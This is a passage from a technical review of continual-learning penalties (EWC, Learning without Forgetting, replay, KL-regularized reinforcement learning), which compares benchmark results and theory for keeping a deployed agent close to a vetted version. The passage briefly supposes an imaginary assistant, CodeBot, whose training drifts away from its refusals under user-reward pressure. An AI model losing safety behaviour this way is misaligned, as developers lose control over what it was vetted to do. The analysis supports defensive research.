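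The choice of method had a larger effect on λ. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version, so a value copied from another paper could make the penalty far too weak or too strong. These comparisons also used whichever λ gave the best results at the end of the runs, whereas the developer of a deployed agent would have to choose λ before knowing what the agent will learn.

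The empirical Fisher makes the problem with confident models worse. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient for that answer's raw score is 0.0001, about a hundredth of what the exact calculation gives. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that this is a major reason EWC performs poorly. They propose reversing the signs of the raw scores when computing importance, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients.

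They tried both versions on a model that learned four tasks combining images and text, one after another. The second task asks whether a statement about two photographs is true. After all four tasks, accuracy on it had fallen from 73% to 52% with ordinary EWC, but only to 67% with their correction, and accuracy on new tasks hardly changed. This supports their diagnosis, although the reversed scores no longer measure how sensitive the model's actual outputs are.

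In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) traces the problem to the empirical Fisher, which to first order penalizes changes in the loss on each old example. A well-fitted example has a nearly flat loss, so it contributes little to the penalty, even though later training can still make the model forget it. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient, which removes this imbalance. On ImageNet-R, an image-classification test, the change improved accuracy over EWC by 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

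### More than two tasks

The Bayesian derivation covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues described keeping the penalty centred on the weights after task A and adding another centred on the weights after task B. Huszár showed that this counts A twice, because the first penalty had already influenced the weights after B.

Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and the weight matters equally to both. Training on B with the penalty from A ends at 0.5, the correct compromise. If task C doesn't use this weight, the weight should stay at 0.5. But with one penalty centered on 0 and another on 0.5, training on C moves it to 0.25. Huszár's correction is to use a single penalty, centered on the latest weights, whose strength is the sum of the Fisher values from all earlier tasks. This also keeps storage constant as the number of tasks grows.

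Huszár acknowledged that tuning λ separately for each task could hide the bias. When he published the objection as a letter, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018), he still called EWC remarkably effective. In *Reply to Huszár* (2018), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues defended their penalty as "empirically valid".

The corrected version uses a rolling anchor, in which the latest model becomes the reference after each round. This makes sense if every task deserves equal weight, but it lets drift build up from round to round, as Li and Hoiem's recomputed outputs do. A developer who wants an agent to stay close to its vetted version may therefore prefer a fixed anchor, which never changes.

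*Progress & Compress* (2018) introduced online EWC, which closely follows Huszár's proposal but adds deliberate forgetting. After each task, the trainer multiplies the accumulated Fisher values by a decay factor and then adds the new ones. With a factor of 0.9, a task's contribution falls to about 12% of its original size after twenty more tasks. This frees capacity for new learning, but in a deployed agent it would gradually remove the protection of whatever the vetted model had learned first. Averaging the Fisher values instead of adding them has a similar effect. If a weight has a Fisher value of 10 for the first task and close to 0 for the next nine, its average is about 1.

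### Other measures of importance

Synaptic Intelligence, from Zenke and colleagues, also uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights, but estimates importance during training instead of at the end. At each step, it measures how much the change in a weight reduced the loss by multiplying that change by the slope of the loss. It adds up these reductions over the task and divides the total by the square of the weight's overall change plus a small constant to prevent division by zero.

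In a simple case, this penalty equals EWC's. Suppose the loss is 5w² and training moves w from 1 to 0. The loss falls by 5 and the squared movement is 1, so the importance is 5 and the penalty for a later change of δ in w is 5δ². The curvature of this loss is 10, and EWC's penalty with that value is ½ × 10 × δ², which is also 5δ². Zenke and colleagues note that the two can differ when curvature varies during training, but the methods performed about equally well on rearranged digits.

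Synaptic Intelligence measures each weight's importance over the whole course of training, so it can still identify which weights helped when the loss is flat at the end. However, random variation between batches usually makes it overestimate importance, so λ has to be smaller to compensate. It also has to run while the model learns the behaviour the developer wants to protect, so a developer with an already trained and vetted model would have to repeat that training to use it.

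*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) avoids this requirement and needs no labels. It runs inputs through the finished network and measures how strongly the overall size of the output responds to each weight. Liu and Chang write the importance as the absolute slope of the output's length:

Ωᵢ = |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂wᵢ|

Here f(x) is the list of raw scores for input x. For each score, the slope grows with the score's absolute value. Memory Aware Synapses therefore strongly protects weights that keep an answer's score far below zero. Liu and Chang call this redundant, because such an answer has almost no probability and small changes in its score hardly affect the output. A developer might still want this protection if the unlikely answer were a harmful action.

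Because the method needs only inputs, an agent could keep updating its importance values from ordinary use. *Memory Aware Synapses* presents this as an advantage, since the network then retains what it uses often and can forget the rest. This could be a serious weakness for safety behaviours, because requests that call for a refusal may be rare in everyday use. The weights behind those refusals could then receive little protection unless the developer includes such requests among the inputs.

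## How well did the two kinds of penalty prevent forgetting in image classification?

By 2018, Kirkpatrick et al. and Zenke et al. had found that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) worked well, but two other groups had reported dramatic failures. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) showed that the results depend heavily on whether the network receives a task label at test time.

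### Three ways of testing the same network

The main example, split MNIST, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), each a separate task. A network learns the pairs one at a time and is then tested on all five under one of three conditions.

In task-incremental learning, the easiest condition, each test image comes with a label identifying its pair, so the network only has to choose between two digits. In domain-incremental learning there is no label, and the network has to decide whether the image shows the first or second digit of a pair, without identifying which pair. This amounts to telling even digits from odd ones. In class-incremental learning the network has to identify the digit itself, so it must work out the pair as well.

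The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, from 20 runs. Generative replay trains a second network to produce images like those of earlier tasks, and the old classifier labels the generated images.

| Method | With a task label | Without a task label | Must identify the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
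| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

When the network was given a task label, EWC closed about nine tenths of the accuracy gap between no protection and joint training. Without the label, in a condition where guessing would score 50%, EWC closed about an eighth of the gap and Learning without Forgetting closed just under a third. When the network had to identify the task itself, the weight penalties did not prevent forgetting. They scored about 20%, which is what a network gets if it recognises the last pair of digits perfectly and misnames every earlier digit.

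Li and Hoiem gave each task its own output layer, so their results also come from the easiest condition. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that preventing forgetting isn't difficult in that condition, because a developer could train a separate network for each task. The challenge is to do better than separate networks by using what a shared network learns on one task to help with others.

A deployed agent rarely gets a label showing which stage of its training a request relates to. Van de Ven and Tolias illustrate the second condition with an agent that has to survive in different environments without needing to identify them. An assistant that must recognise a request as dangerous before refusing it may be closer to the third condition.

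Van de Ven and Tolias's other test used ten tasks of digit images, with the pixels rearranged differently for each task. The weight penalties did better than the output penalty, reversing the earlier result. Without a task label, EWC scored 94.3% and Synaptic Intelligence 95.3%, compared with 78.5% for no protection and 72.6% for Learning without Forgetting, the output penalty. Learning without Forgetting also did worse than no protection with a label (69.8% against 81.8%). Van de Ven and Tolias presume that it failed because images with differently rearranged pixels have nothing in common. Their setup also increased the penalty's share of the loss with each task, until the new labels counted for only a tenth, which may have hindered new learning.

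Kirkpatrick and colleagues first demonstrated EWC on digit images with rearranged pixels, a test that suits weight penalties. Even on this test, EWC scored only 25.0% when the network had to identify the rearrangement as well as the digit, while generative replay scored 92.2%.

Replaying stored images was also far more effective than the weight penalties in the hardest condition. On both tests, one stored image per class was enough to beat them all. Van de Ven and Tolias caution that handwritten digits are easy to generate, so generative replay might not do as well on more complicated images. Replaying stored images avoids this problem, but privacy or space limits may prevent a developer from keeping them.

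### Simpler methods on the same test

Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, ran split MNIST under the same three conditions and found that much simpler methods matched the weight penalties. One was changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With a task label and no penalty, a network scored 93.5% with the Adam optimizer, but 98.0% with plain gradient descent and 98.1% with Adagrad. EWC with Adam scored 97.7%.

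Hsu and colleagues suggest that Adagrad works because it makes smaller updates to weights that past tasks used often. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. EWC's Fisher values are also averages of squared gradients, so both methods protect weights according to similar measures. Adagrad doesn't require marked boundaries between tasks, which would help an agent that learns from a continuous stream.

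A plain weight penalty also did at least as well as EWC, scoring 98.2% with a task label and 66.0% without one, against EWC's 97.7% and 58.9%. This conflicts with Kirkpatrick and colleagues' finding that a uniform penalty kept the network from properly learning a second set of rearranged digits. The benefit of estimating each weight's importance therefore seems to depend on the test.

Hsu and colleagues also tested replay with the same amount of extra memory that online EWC uses for old weights and their importance values. Replay did much better on this test. The memory held about 1,100 images, and replay scored 95.2% without a task label and 90.8% when the network had to identify the task. Storing the pixels more compactly made room for about 4,400 images and raised these scores to 97.1% and 95.6%.

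The high scores for unprotected networks may partly reflect brief training. Hsu and colleagues trained on each pair of digits for about 375 steps, whereas van de Ven and Tolias used 2,000, which gave the network more time to forget. With Adam and no penalty, van de Ven and Tolias's networks scored 87.2%, compared with 93.5% for Hsu and colleagues' networks. Hsu and colleagues also found that networks trained with weight penalties kept losing accuracy as the sequence of tasks grew longer, and they questioned whether such methods fundamentally address catastrophic forgetting.

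### Ten tasks of photographs

Classifying digits is very easy, so results on photographs deserve more weight. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) compared 11 methods on Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. The survey divided the classes at random into ten tasks of 20 and always supplied the task label, so guessing among a task's 20 classes would score 5%. The networks were trained from scratch.

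The table shows average accuracy after all ten tasks. Forgetting is how many points accuracy on a task fell, on average, after the network first learned it, and a negative value means accuracy rose. The wide network has more units in each layer and about two and a half times as many weights as the base network.

| Method | Base network: accuracy | Base network: forgetting | Wide network: accuracy | Wide network: forgetting |
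|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.3% | 26.9 | 25.3% | 24.2 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 33.9% | 15.8 | 33.9% | 15.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 41.9% | 3.1 | 46.8% | 1.2 |
| EWC | 42.4% | 7.5 | 31.1% | 17.1 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 46.9% | 1.6 | 45.1% | 2.6 |
| iCaRL | 47.3% | −1.1 | 44.2% | −1.4 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | 0.0 | 47.6% | 0.0 |
| Joint training | 55.7% | n/a | 57.3% | n/a |

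Instead of using a penalty, PackNet frees the weights that matter least after each task and permanently freezes the rest, so later tasks can train only the freed weights. It forgets nothing, but it needs a task label to select the right weights, and it eventually runs out of free ones.

On the base network, EWC and Learning without Forgetting each closed about 60% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and Memory Aware Synapses closed about three quarters of it. All three beat a basic form of replay with 4,500 stored images, which reached 37.3% accuracy. So replay's large advantage on digits doesn't hold in every test with task labels. iCaRL, which combines stored images with an output penalty, did better than either alone.

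Learning without Forgetting (an output penalty) and EWC (a weight penalty) reached about the same final accuracy on the base network, although EWC forgot more than twice as much. The network trained with Learning without Forgetting must therefore have learned each new task less well in the first place.

On the wide network, EWC fell to 31.1% while Learning without Forgetting rose to 46.8%. EWC did best on the smallest network, where it scored 45.1% with less than one point of forgetting. De Lange and colleagues saw that several networks overfit, or matched their training images too closely to do well on new ones, but the study didn't isolate the cause of EWC's decline. Making the network deeper instead of wider hurt every method, including joint training.

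When the experiment was repeated with the tasks in two other orders, Learning without Forgetting, the output penalty, beat EWC on the wide network by about 14 points or more each time. The extra width didn't always help it, though. In one order its accuracy fell from 43.5% on the base network to 42.7% on the wide one. EWC's accuracy on the base network ranged from 34.1% to 42.4% depending on the order, so gaps of a few points in the table are not good evidence that one method is better.

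If EWC does get worse as networks widen, it would be a poor choice for anchoring a modern agent. But the wide network has only about nine million weights, so these results may not hold for a large language model.

### The defence of Learning without Forgetting

Researchers had come to treat Learning without Forgetting as a weak baseline that couldn't cope with long sequences of tasks. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) attributed its poor results to the networks on which others had tested it. Oren and Wolf divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into as many as 20 tasks and Tiny ImageNet into 40, and supplied the task label throughout.

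Their first network resembled AlexNet and used dropout. They then removed dropout, switched to a wide residual network (a more modern design of about the same size) and finally added data augmentation, which randomly shifts, flips and recolours the training images.

| Method and network | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting, AlexNet-like with dropout | 31.3% | 25.0% |
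| Learning without Forgetting, AlexNet-like without dropout | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting, wide residual network | 79.4% | 72.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting, wide residual network and augmentation | 86.6% | 78.6% |
| EWC, AlexNet-like with dropout | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| EWC, AlexNet-like with dropout and augmentation | 75.2% | 63.8% |
| Joint training, wide residual network and augmentation | 93.2% | 86.7% |

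Removing dropout made by far the largest difference, cutting average forgetting on the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks from 54 points to 3. Oren and Wolf explain that dropout makes the penalty act on a random selection of weights at each step, regardless of how much the old tasks depend on them.

De Lange and colleagues also found that dropout could badly weaken the output penalty. On their smallest network, it reduced Learning without Forgetting's accuracy from 44.1% to 31.6%. But they didn't use dropout in their main Tiny ImageNet comparison, so it can't explain the method's modest 41.9% accuracy there.

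Augmentation mostly helped the network learn the tasks rather than remember them. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 80.3% but reduced forgetting by only 1.8 points, because there was little forgetting left to prevent. Augmentation also raised the accuracy of joint training on the same tasks by 13 points.

Oren and Wolf concluded that a properly equipped Learning without Forgetting beats the other methods they tested, but their comparison with EWC mixes the effects of the penalty and the network. EWC did poorly on the wide residual network, so they reported its results on the older one. Without dropout on that older network, Learning without Forgetting was only 1.5 points ahead of EWC on the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, and with five tasks it was 2 points behind. The results support the narrower claim that, unlike EWC, the output penalty could benefit from a better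 network.

They suggest that the cause is batch normalization, a component of residual networks that rescales features using statistics of the data. Those statistics shift from task to task, which they think a penalty on outputs handles better than a penalty on weights. Their defence also doesn't address the poor results without task labels, because they didn't test that condition, and they excluded replay from the comparison.

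### Choosing the penalty's strength without old data

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the strength of the weight penalties using information that a real continual learner would not have. Van de Ven and Tolias tried a range of values for the strength, λ, and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on the test sets of all the tasks. They acknowledge that this breaks the rule against revisiting old data, but they wanted to give the penalties the best possible chance. This advantage makes the failures of EWC and Synaptic Intelligence without task labels more convincing.

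The search also helps explain why other researchers had reported poor results for EWC on split MNIST even with a task label. The best values of λ were several orders of magnitude larger than the values researchers usually tried. Van de Ven and Tolias attribute this to each pair of digits being easy to tell apart, which makes the Fisher values so small that λ has to be large to compensate. Hsu and colleagues also found that the best and worst settings for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence gave very different results, and expected automatic tuning to be difficult in practice.

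De Lange and colleagues devised a way to set the penalty's strength using only the new task's data. The trainer first fine-tunes a copy of the network without a penalty and records its best accuracy on the new task. The trainer then starts again with a very strong penalty. If accuracy on the new task falls more than 20% short of the fine-tuned copy's, the trainer halves the strength and tries again. For example, if fine-tuning reaches 60%, the penalized network must reach at least 48%.

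Memory Aware Synapses had been less sensitive to its settings than EWC and Synaptic Intelligence in earlier trials, and De Lange and colleagues credit this for its lead over both under the new procedure. They also carry each reduced strength over to the next task, so the penalty can only get weaker. If one task is hard to learn under a strong penalty, the penalty is weaker during all later tasks too.

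The procedure could be dangerous for an agent like the imaginary CodeBot, whose users' reactions reward it for refusing less. It would count CodeBot's failure to learn to refuse less as a lack of plasticity, and keep weakening the penalty until CodeBot had learned most of the change. A developer who still had the prompts that evaluators used on the vetted version could instead measure retention directly and strengthen the penalty when retention fell.

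### Pretrained networks

Most of these networks began with random weights, whereas developers now usually start from a model already trained on a great deal of data. De Lange and colleagues came closer to this in two further comparisons, which used an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. In one, the network learned ten groups of species in sequence from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. In the other, it learned eight very different datasets in sequence, including flowers, cars, human actions, letters and digits. The table gives each method's best average accuracy.

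| Method | Ten groups of species | Eight different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 48.0% | 30.6% |
| EWC | 54.0% | 42.0% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 54.6% | 45.7% |
| PackNet | 60.6% | 64.9% |

On these very different tasks, the weight penalties did better than the output penalty, Learning without Forgetting, and PackNet did much better than both. De Lange and colleagues attribute the poor performance of Learning without Forgetting to the large shifts between tasks. However, their AlexNet used dropout, which Oren and Wolf later found badly harms the method, so the dissimilar images may not be the only cause.

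Rannen Triki and colleagues added an extra feature penalty to Learning without Forgetting. This raised its accuracy at classifying species from 45.4% to 53.3% when the tasks were learned in one order, but made little difference in another order.

Learning a small task could also cause forgetting. When the networks learned the fungi, which had only five classes and 645 training images, accuracy on earlier groups dipped noticeably under EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses. De Lange and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to this narrow set of images. An update to an anchored agent therefore isn't necessarily safe just because it uses little data.

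In the 2026 experiments by Hess and colleagues, each new part of the data resembled the earlier ones. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network's final features gave an accuracy of 78.3% without protection and 79.9% with Learning without Forgetting, an output penalty. Replay scored 79.4% with about 3% of the images from each earlier part and 80.6% with about 15%. Joint training on all the data so far scored 82.8%. The output penalty therefore helped about as much as storing a modest number of old images, but these networks also began with random weights.

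Hess and colleagues note that much recent continual-learning research starts from large pretrained models and changes them very little. Some methods freeze the network and only store typical features for each new class. Others train at a very low learning rate or add small trainable modules called adapters. These approaches reduce forgetting largely by limiting how much the pretrained network has to learn, so their success is weak evidence that a penalty could protect an agent through large and repeated updates.

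## Why does it matter which inputs the penalty is computed on?

An output penalty constrains a model only on its anchor inputs, so the outputs on other inputs can change without adding to the penalty. Learning without Forgetting worked fairly well when used to add birds to a photograph classifier, but badly when used to add handwritten digits. A model with a single weight can show why.

### A model with one weight

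Let the model be f(x) = wx, with w = 1 in the reference model. The new task asks for the output 2 on the input x = 1. The old task used the input x = 4, where the reference model's output is 4. Suppose the trainer computes the penalty at the new input, as Learning without Forgetting does, and weights it equally with the loss on the new task:

total loss = (w − 2)² + (w − 1)²

The minimum is at w = 1.5, so the output at the old input moves from 4 to 6. The squared change there is 4, sixteen times the 0.25 at the anchor input, so a developer who watched only the penalty would badly underestimate the drift.

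If the trainer computes the penalty at the old input instead, the second term becomes (4w − 4)², or 16(w − 1)². Training then ends at w ≈ 1.06, and the old output moves only to 4.24. But the new output is also about 1.06, so the model has barely learned the new task. No value of w satisfies both tasks, because preserving the old output requires w = 1 and reaching the new target requires w = 2.

EWC gives the same answer. If we treat the model's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher information at an input x is x². At the old input this is 16, so the weight penalty is again proportional to 16(w − 1)². The match is exact because a linear model's outputs change in proportion to its weights. EWC therefore also depends on the choice of inputs, and using the Fisher information at the new input would again give w = 1.5.

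A stronger penalty can't, in general, make up for badly chosen anchor inputs. It can when there is only one weight, where a developer could get the same protection by keeping the anchor at the new input and raising λ to 16. But in the earlier two-weight model, the output on task B's input depends only on w₁. If the trainer anchors the model at that input, w₂ never moves, and the errors on A and B add up to 0.5 whatever the value of λ. Anchoring at A's input let both errors fall to zero.

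The same thing happens in real networks. On digits with rearranged pixels and no task label, Learning without Forgetting scored 72.6%. The score was 97.4% when van de Ven and Tolias computed the same distillation loss on images from a generator trained to imitate earlier tasks.

### When the model has to work out the task

Both kinds of penalty failed when a network had to work out which task an image came from. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) describes a network that has learned four pairs of digits, ending with 6 and 7, and is then shown a 1. If it is told that the image belongs to the first pair, it only has to choose between 0 and 1, and it can still do that. If it has to choose among all the digits, it may answer 7, because it was trained on 7s more recently.

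Suppose the network's raw scores on this picture are 0 for "0", 5 for "1" and 8 for "7". Even if a penalty had kept the first two scores exactly as they were after the first task, the network would still answer 7. It never learned to tell 1s from 7s, so the mistake isn't due to forgetting. No stage of training showed it both digits, and the reference model had no output for 7 when it learned to recognise 1s.

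A weight penalty doesn't add the missing comparison. The weights that lead only to the "7" output had no effect on the first task's answers, so their Fisher values for that task are zero and the penalty doesn't restrict them. Even freezing every older weight would not teach the network to give "7" a low score on pictures of 1s.

An output penalty computed on new images can interfere with learning the new digits. In van de Ven and Tolias's version of this test, the recorded probabilities cover only the old digits, and the trainer adds a zero for each new one. On a picture of a new digit, such as a 7, the label pushes the probability of "7" up while the penalty pushes it down. On a picture of an old digit, such as a 1, the same zero would be correct. When they computed the penalty on generated pictures of earlier digits, accuracy on the five pairs was 91.8%, compared with 23.9% for Learning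 without Forgetting, which uses the new images.

Farquhar and Gal's experiments support this explanation. When networks trained with EWC had to choose among all ten outputs, they classified only the most recent pair of classes correctly. Farquhar and Gal then trained networks the same way but, at test time, blocked every output except the two for the correct pair. All the methods they tested succeeded under this condition. The networks could still tell apart the two classes within each pair, so their earlier errors came only from confusing classes in different pairs.

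CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, could have this problem if it learned to help with a new kind of request that closely resembles one it should refuse. Unless the anchor inputs include the kind it should refuse, nothing in the update teaches it to tell the two apart. Farquhar and Gal argue that such resemblances are normal in practice, and that tests with rearranged pixels hide the problem. A network is uncertain about a scrambled image, but it can be confidently wrong about a new situation that looks like an old one.

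### Penalties derived from a prior

In *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2019) trace the weakness of weight penalties to an assumption in the penalties' derivation. EWC and related methods, which they call prior-focused, use a simple approximation to the posterior after task A as the prior for task B. These methods work only if the approximation is good enough to replace the old data. The alternative is to keep the original prior p(w) and use stored or generated examples to estimate ln p(A | w), which measures how well the current weights fit the old data.

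To compare the two approaches, Farquhar and Gal analyzed variational continual learning, which keeps an approximate probability distribution over the weights and penalizes its KL divergence from the previous one, used as the prior. One version also stores a few old examples and trains on them briefly after each task. With 40 stored images per pair of digits, this version did much better than the penalty alone when the network had to name the digit. Farquhar and Gal then reset the prior before every task, which removed information about earlier tasks from the penalty. Accuracy stayed the same, which showed that the stored images were responsible for all of the method's success.

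That result comes from one easy dataset. On digits with rearranged pixels, the full method did well but stored images alone did not, so the penalty can help. Farquhar and Gal also found that, after the first task, the approximate posterior was no more certain about datasets the network had already seen than about new ones, though it should have been.

### How much a learner has to remember

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) analyzes continual learning without assuming any particular method. Each task has a set of all the weight settings that meet some standard, such as a maximum error. An optimal learner must finish each task with weights that belong to that task's set and to the sets of all earlier tasks.

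In the two-weight model, any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 solve task A, and these weights form a line. Training on A stops at one point on that line, (0.5, 0.5). A later task might require w₁ = 0 or w₁ = 3. A learner that stores only the point where it stopped has no record of which other points also solve A.

Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner needs what they call perfect memory, the ability to reconstruct at least one solution from every group of equivalent solutions that past tasks haven't ruled out. The proof assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any such group, and optimality requires that some solution always satisfies every task in the sequence. Perfect memory doesn't necessarily require keeping all the data. Here, A's single input and its target are enough to define the whole line. Storing only (0.5, 0.5) and one importance value per weight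 isn't enough, because it leaves out the fact that a rise in w₂ can offset a fall in w₁.

Their other main claim is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They argue that this holds even for a linear model with a limit on its error. That example is doubtful, because each training example then puts two linear inequalities on the weights, and a learner that had stored them all could find a common solution in polynomial time by linear programming. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Training even a tiny network on a single task is NP-hard, yet gradient descent usually works.

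The result about memory is more relevant to anchoring. Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replay tends to outperform penalties. Stored examples approximately preserve the old set of acceptable solutions, while a penalty relies on a strong assumption about where the old and new sets overlap. This explanation is informal, and a developer who can tolerate some error doesn't need an optimal learner.

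### Theory for linear models

Linear regression allows more exact results. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) explains that the solutions to each linear task form a flat set, such as a line or plane. If all these sets meet, a learner that stays where they meet never forgets.

For a linear model with reference weights w₀, the squared output penalty on a set of stored inputs xₖ can be written as a weight penalty:

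Σₖ (xₖ·w − xₖ·w₀)² = (w − w₀)ᵀ M (w − w₀)

M is the sum of xₖxₖᵀ over the stored inputs. It has an entry for every pair of weights and equals the full Fisher matrix up to a constant. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) cites an earlier proof that a full matrix can in principle eliminate forgetting, but notes that storing one takes a lot of memory. For a model with 1,000 weights, the matrix has a million entries. Fifty stored inputs would take only 50,000 numbers and produce exactly the same penalty as the matrix built from them.

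Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, proved that a penalty with the right matrix can reduce the error to the same order as that of joint training. A uniform penalty can do arbitrarily worse. In their example, the first task's data mostly determine one weight and the second task's data mostly determine another. A uniform penalty strong enough to protect the first weight also keeps the model from learning the second. Their main proof assumes that one set of true weights fits every task, that the inputs are fixed, and that the tasks' inputs vary along the same directions, though by different amounts.

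Karpel and Soudry found a similar failure when only a few weights need to change and the task has fewer examples than the model has weights. They also showed that a uniform penalty is the best diagonal penalty only if every weight starts equally far from its true value. But their analysis assumes that the inputs of all tasks are statistically alike, so it leaves out the change in inputs that caused the failure in the one-weight example. Simple penalties may therefore do worse in practice than their analysis suggests.

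Under similar assumptions, *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong a uniform penalty should be when each update penalizes movement from the latest weights. The best fixed strength grows roughly as T/ln T, where T is the number of tasks. By that rule, a learner facing 1,000 tasks needs a penalty about 33 times stronger than one facing ten. If the true weights differ from task to task, the average error at any fixed strength eventually rises as tasks accumulate. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) shows that increasing the strength over time gives a better worst-case guarantee than keeping it constant, provided that one solution fits all the tasks and they arrive in random order.

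These results make it hard to choose λ once for an agent that will keep learning indefinitely. A fixed anchor would stop drift from building up across rounds. But if each update of a linear model runs to convergence with a uniform penalty toward the vetted weights, the result depends only on those weights and the latest task, so the model loses whatever it learned in between.

Karpel and Soudry showed that a limited number of well-chosen gradient steps per task does almost exactly as well as the best uniform penalty, so a developer who only limits the size of each update is likely to face the same weaknesses.

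### Anchor inputs that resemble the old ones

The obvious remedy is to compute the penalty on inputs that resemble the original ones. A developer could store some of the original inputs, generate imitations, or collect unlabelled inputs from a similar source.

Stored inputs are the most faithful option, but privacy can rule them out. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a diagnostic system that moves from one hospital to another while its original patient data must stay at the first. Conversations with users might raise the same problem for an agent, though prompts that a developer wrote to test it would not.

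Using generated inputs avoids storing the original ones, but the generated inputs have to be realistic. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2018) notes that the random inputs of early pseudorehearsal don't work for complicated data. A trained generator does better but takes a lot of computation. Farquhar and Gal plotted accuracy against training time and found no fast setting of their generative method, though they also found no accurate setting of variational continual learning. Van de Ven and Tolias substantially shortened training by building the generator into the classifier, with little or no loss of accuracy. Their generator also has to learn each new task without forgetting the earlier ones. It does this by training on inputs it generated itself, so its errors could build up.

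Preserving the reference model's full probabilities on these inputs, instead of just its top answer, also helps. On digits with rearranged pixels, where the network had to identify both the digit and the rearrangement, doing so raised the accuracy of generative replay from 92.2% to 96.4%.

Unlabelled inputs are often the easiest to collect because a deployed agent receives them constantly, but few may resemble the requests that safety training covered.

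Even well-chosen anchor inputs protect other inputs only to the extent that the outputs at both change together. In the one-weight model, anchoring at x = 4 limits the change there to 0.24, but the output at x = 10 still changes by 0.59.

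## Do the penalties work for agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A classifier learns from a fixed set of images, but an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. When developers fine-tune language models and other agents this way, they commonly maximize

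average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the learning policy and π₀ is the reference policy. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does in Learning without Forgetting and EWC.

### A price on departure

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. For one situation, let r(a) be the reward for action a. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

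Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so the reweighted reference π* is the best policy.

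Suppose the reference takes some action 1% of the time, and the action earns a reward 1 higher than any alternative. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the action's odds by e, and the best policy takes it 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the best policy takes the action 99.6% of the time. The best policy takes the action half the time at β ≈ 0.22, so a modest change in β can turn a rare action into the usual one. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a reward advantage of 10 at β = 1 also gives 99.6%.

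The penalty discourages an agent from departing from the reference but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the reference takes an action 1% of the time. An agent that always took that action would have a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference, so with a penalty coefficient of β, the penalty could never exceed about 4.6β. A large enough reward will always outweigh that. The penalty rules out only actions that the reference never takes.

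The formula also applies to each situation separately. Where all actions earn the same reward, the best policy is identical to the reference, so in theory the agent forgets only what the reward pushes it to change. In a real network, however, learning in one situation can alter behaviour in another.

### Differences from Learning without Forgetting

Learning without Forgetting puts the reference first in the KL divergence, whereas this objective puts the learning policy first. To see what difference that makes, we can swap the order and solve the objective again. The best policy becomes

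π(a) = β π₀(a) / (μ − r(a))

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the same example, the agent now takes the rare action 10% of the time at β = 1 and 90% at β = 0.1. Forward KL therefore lets the rare action grow more under a strong penalty. Under a weak one it keeps the old behaviour alive 10% of the time, while reverse KL leaves it only 0.4%.

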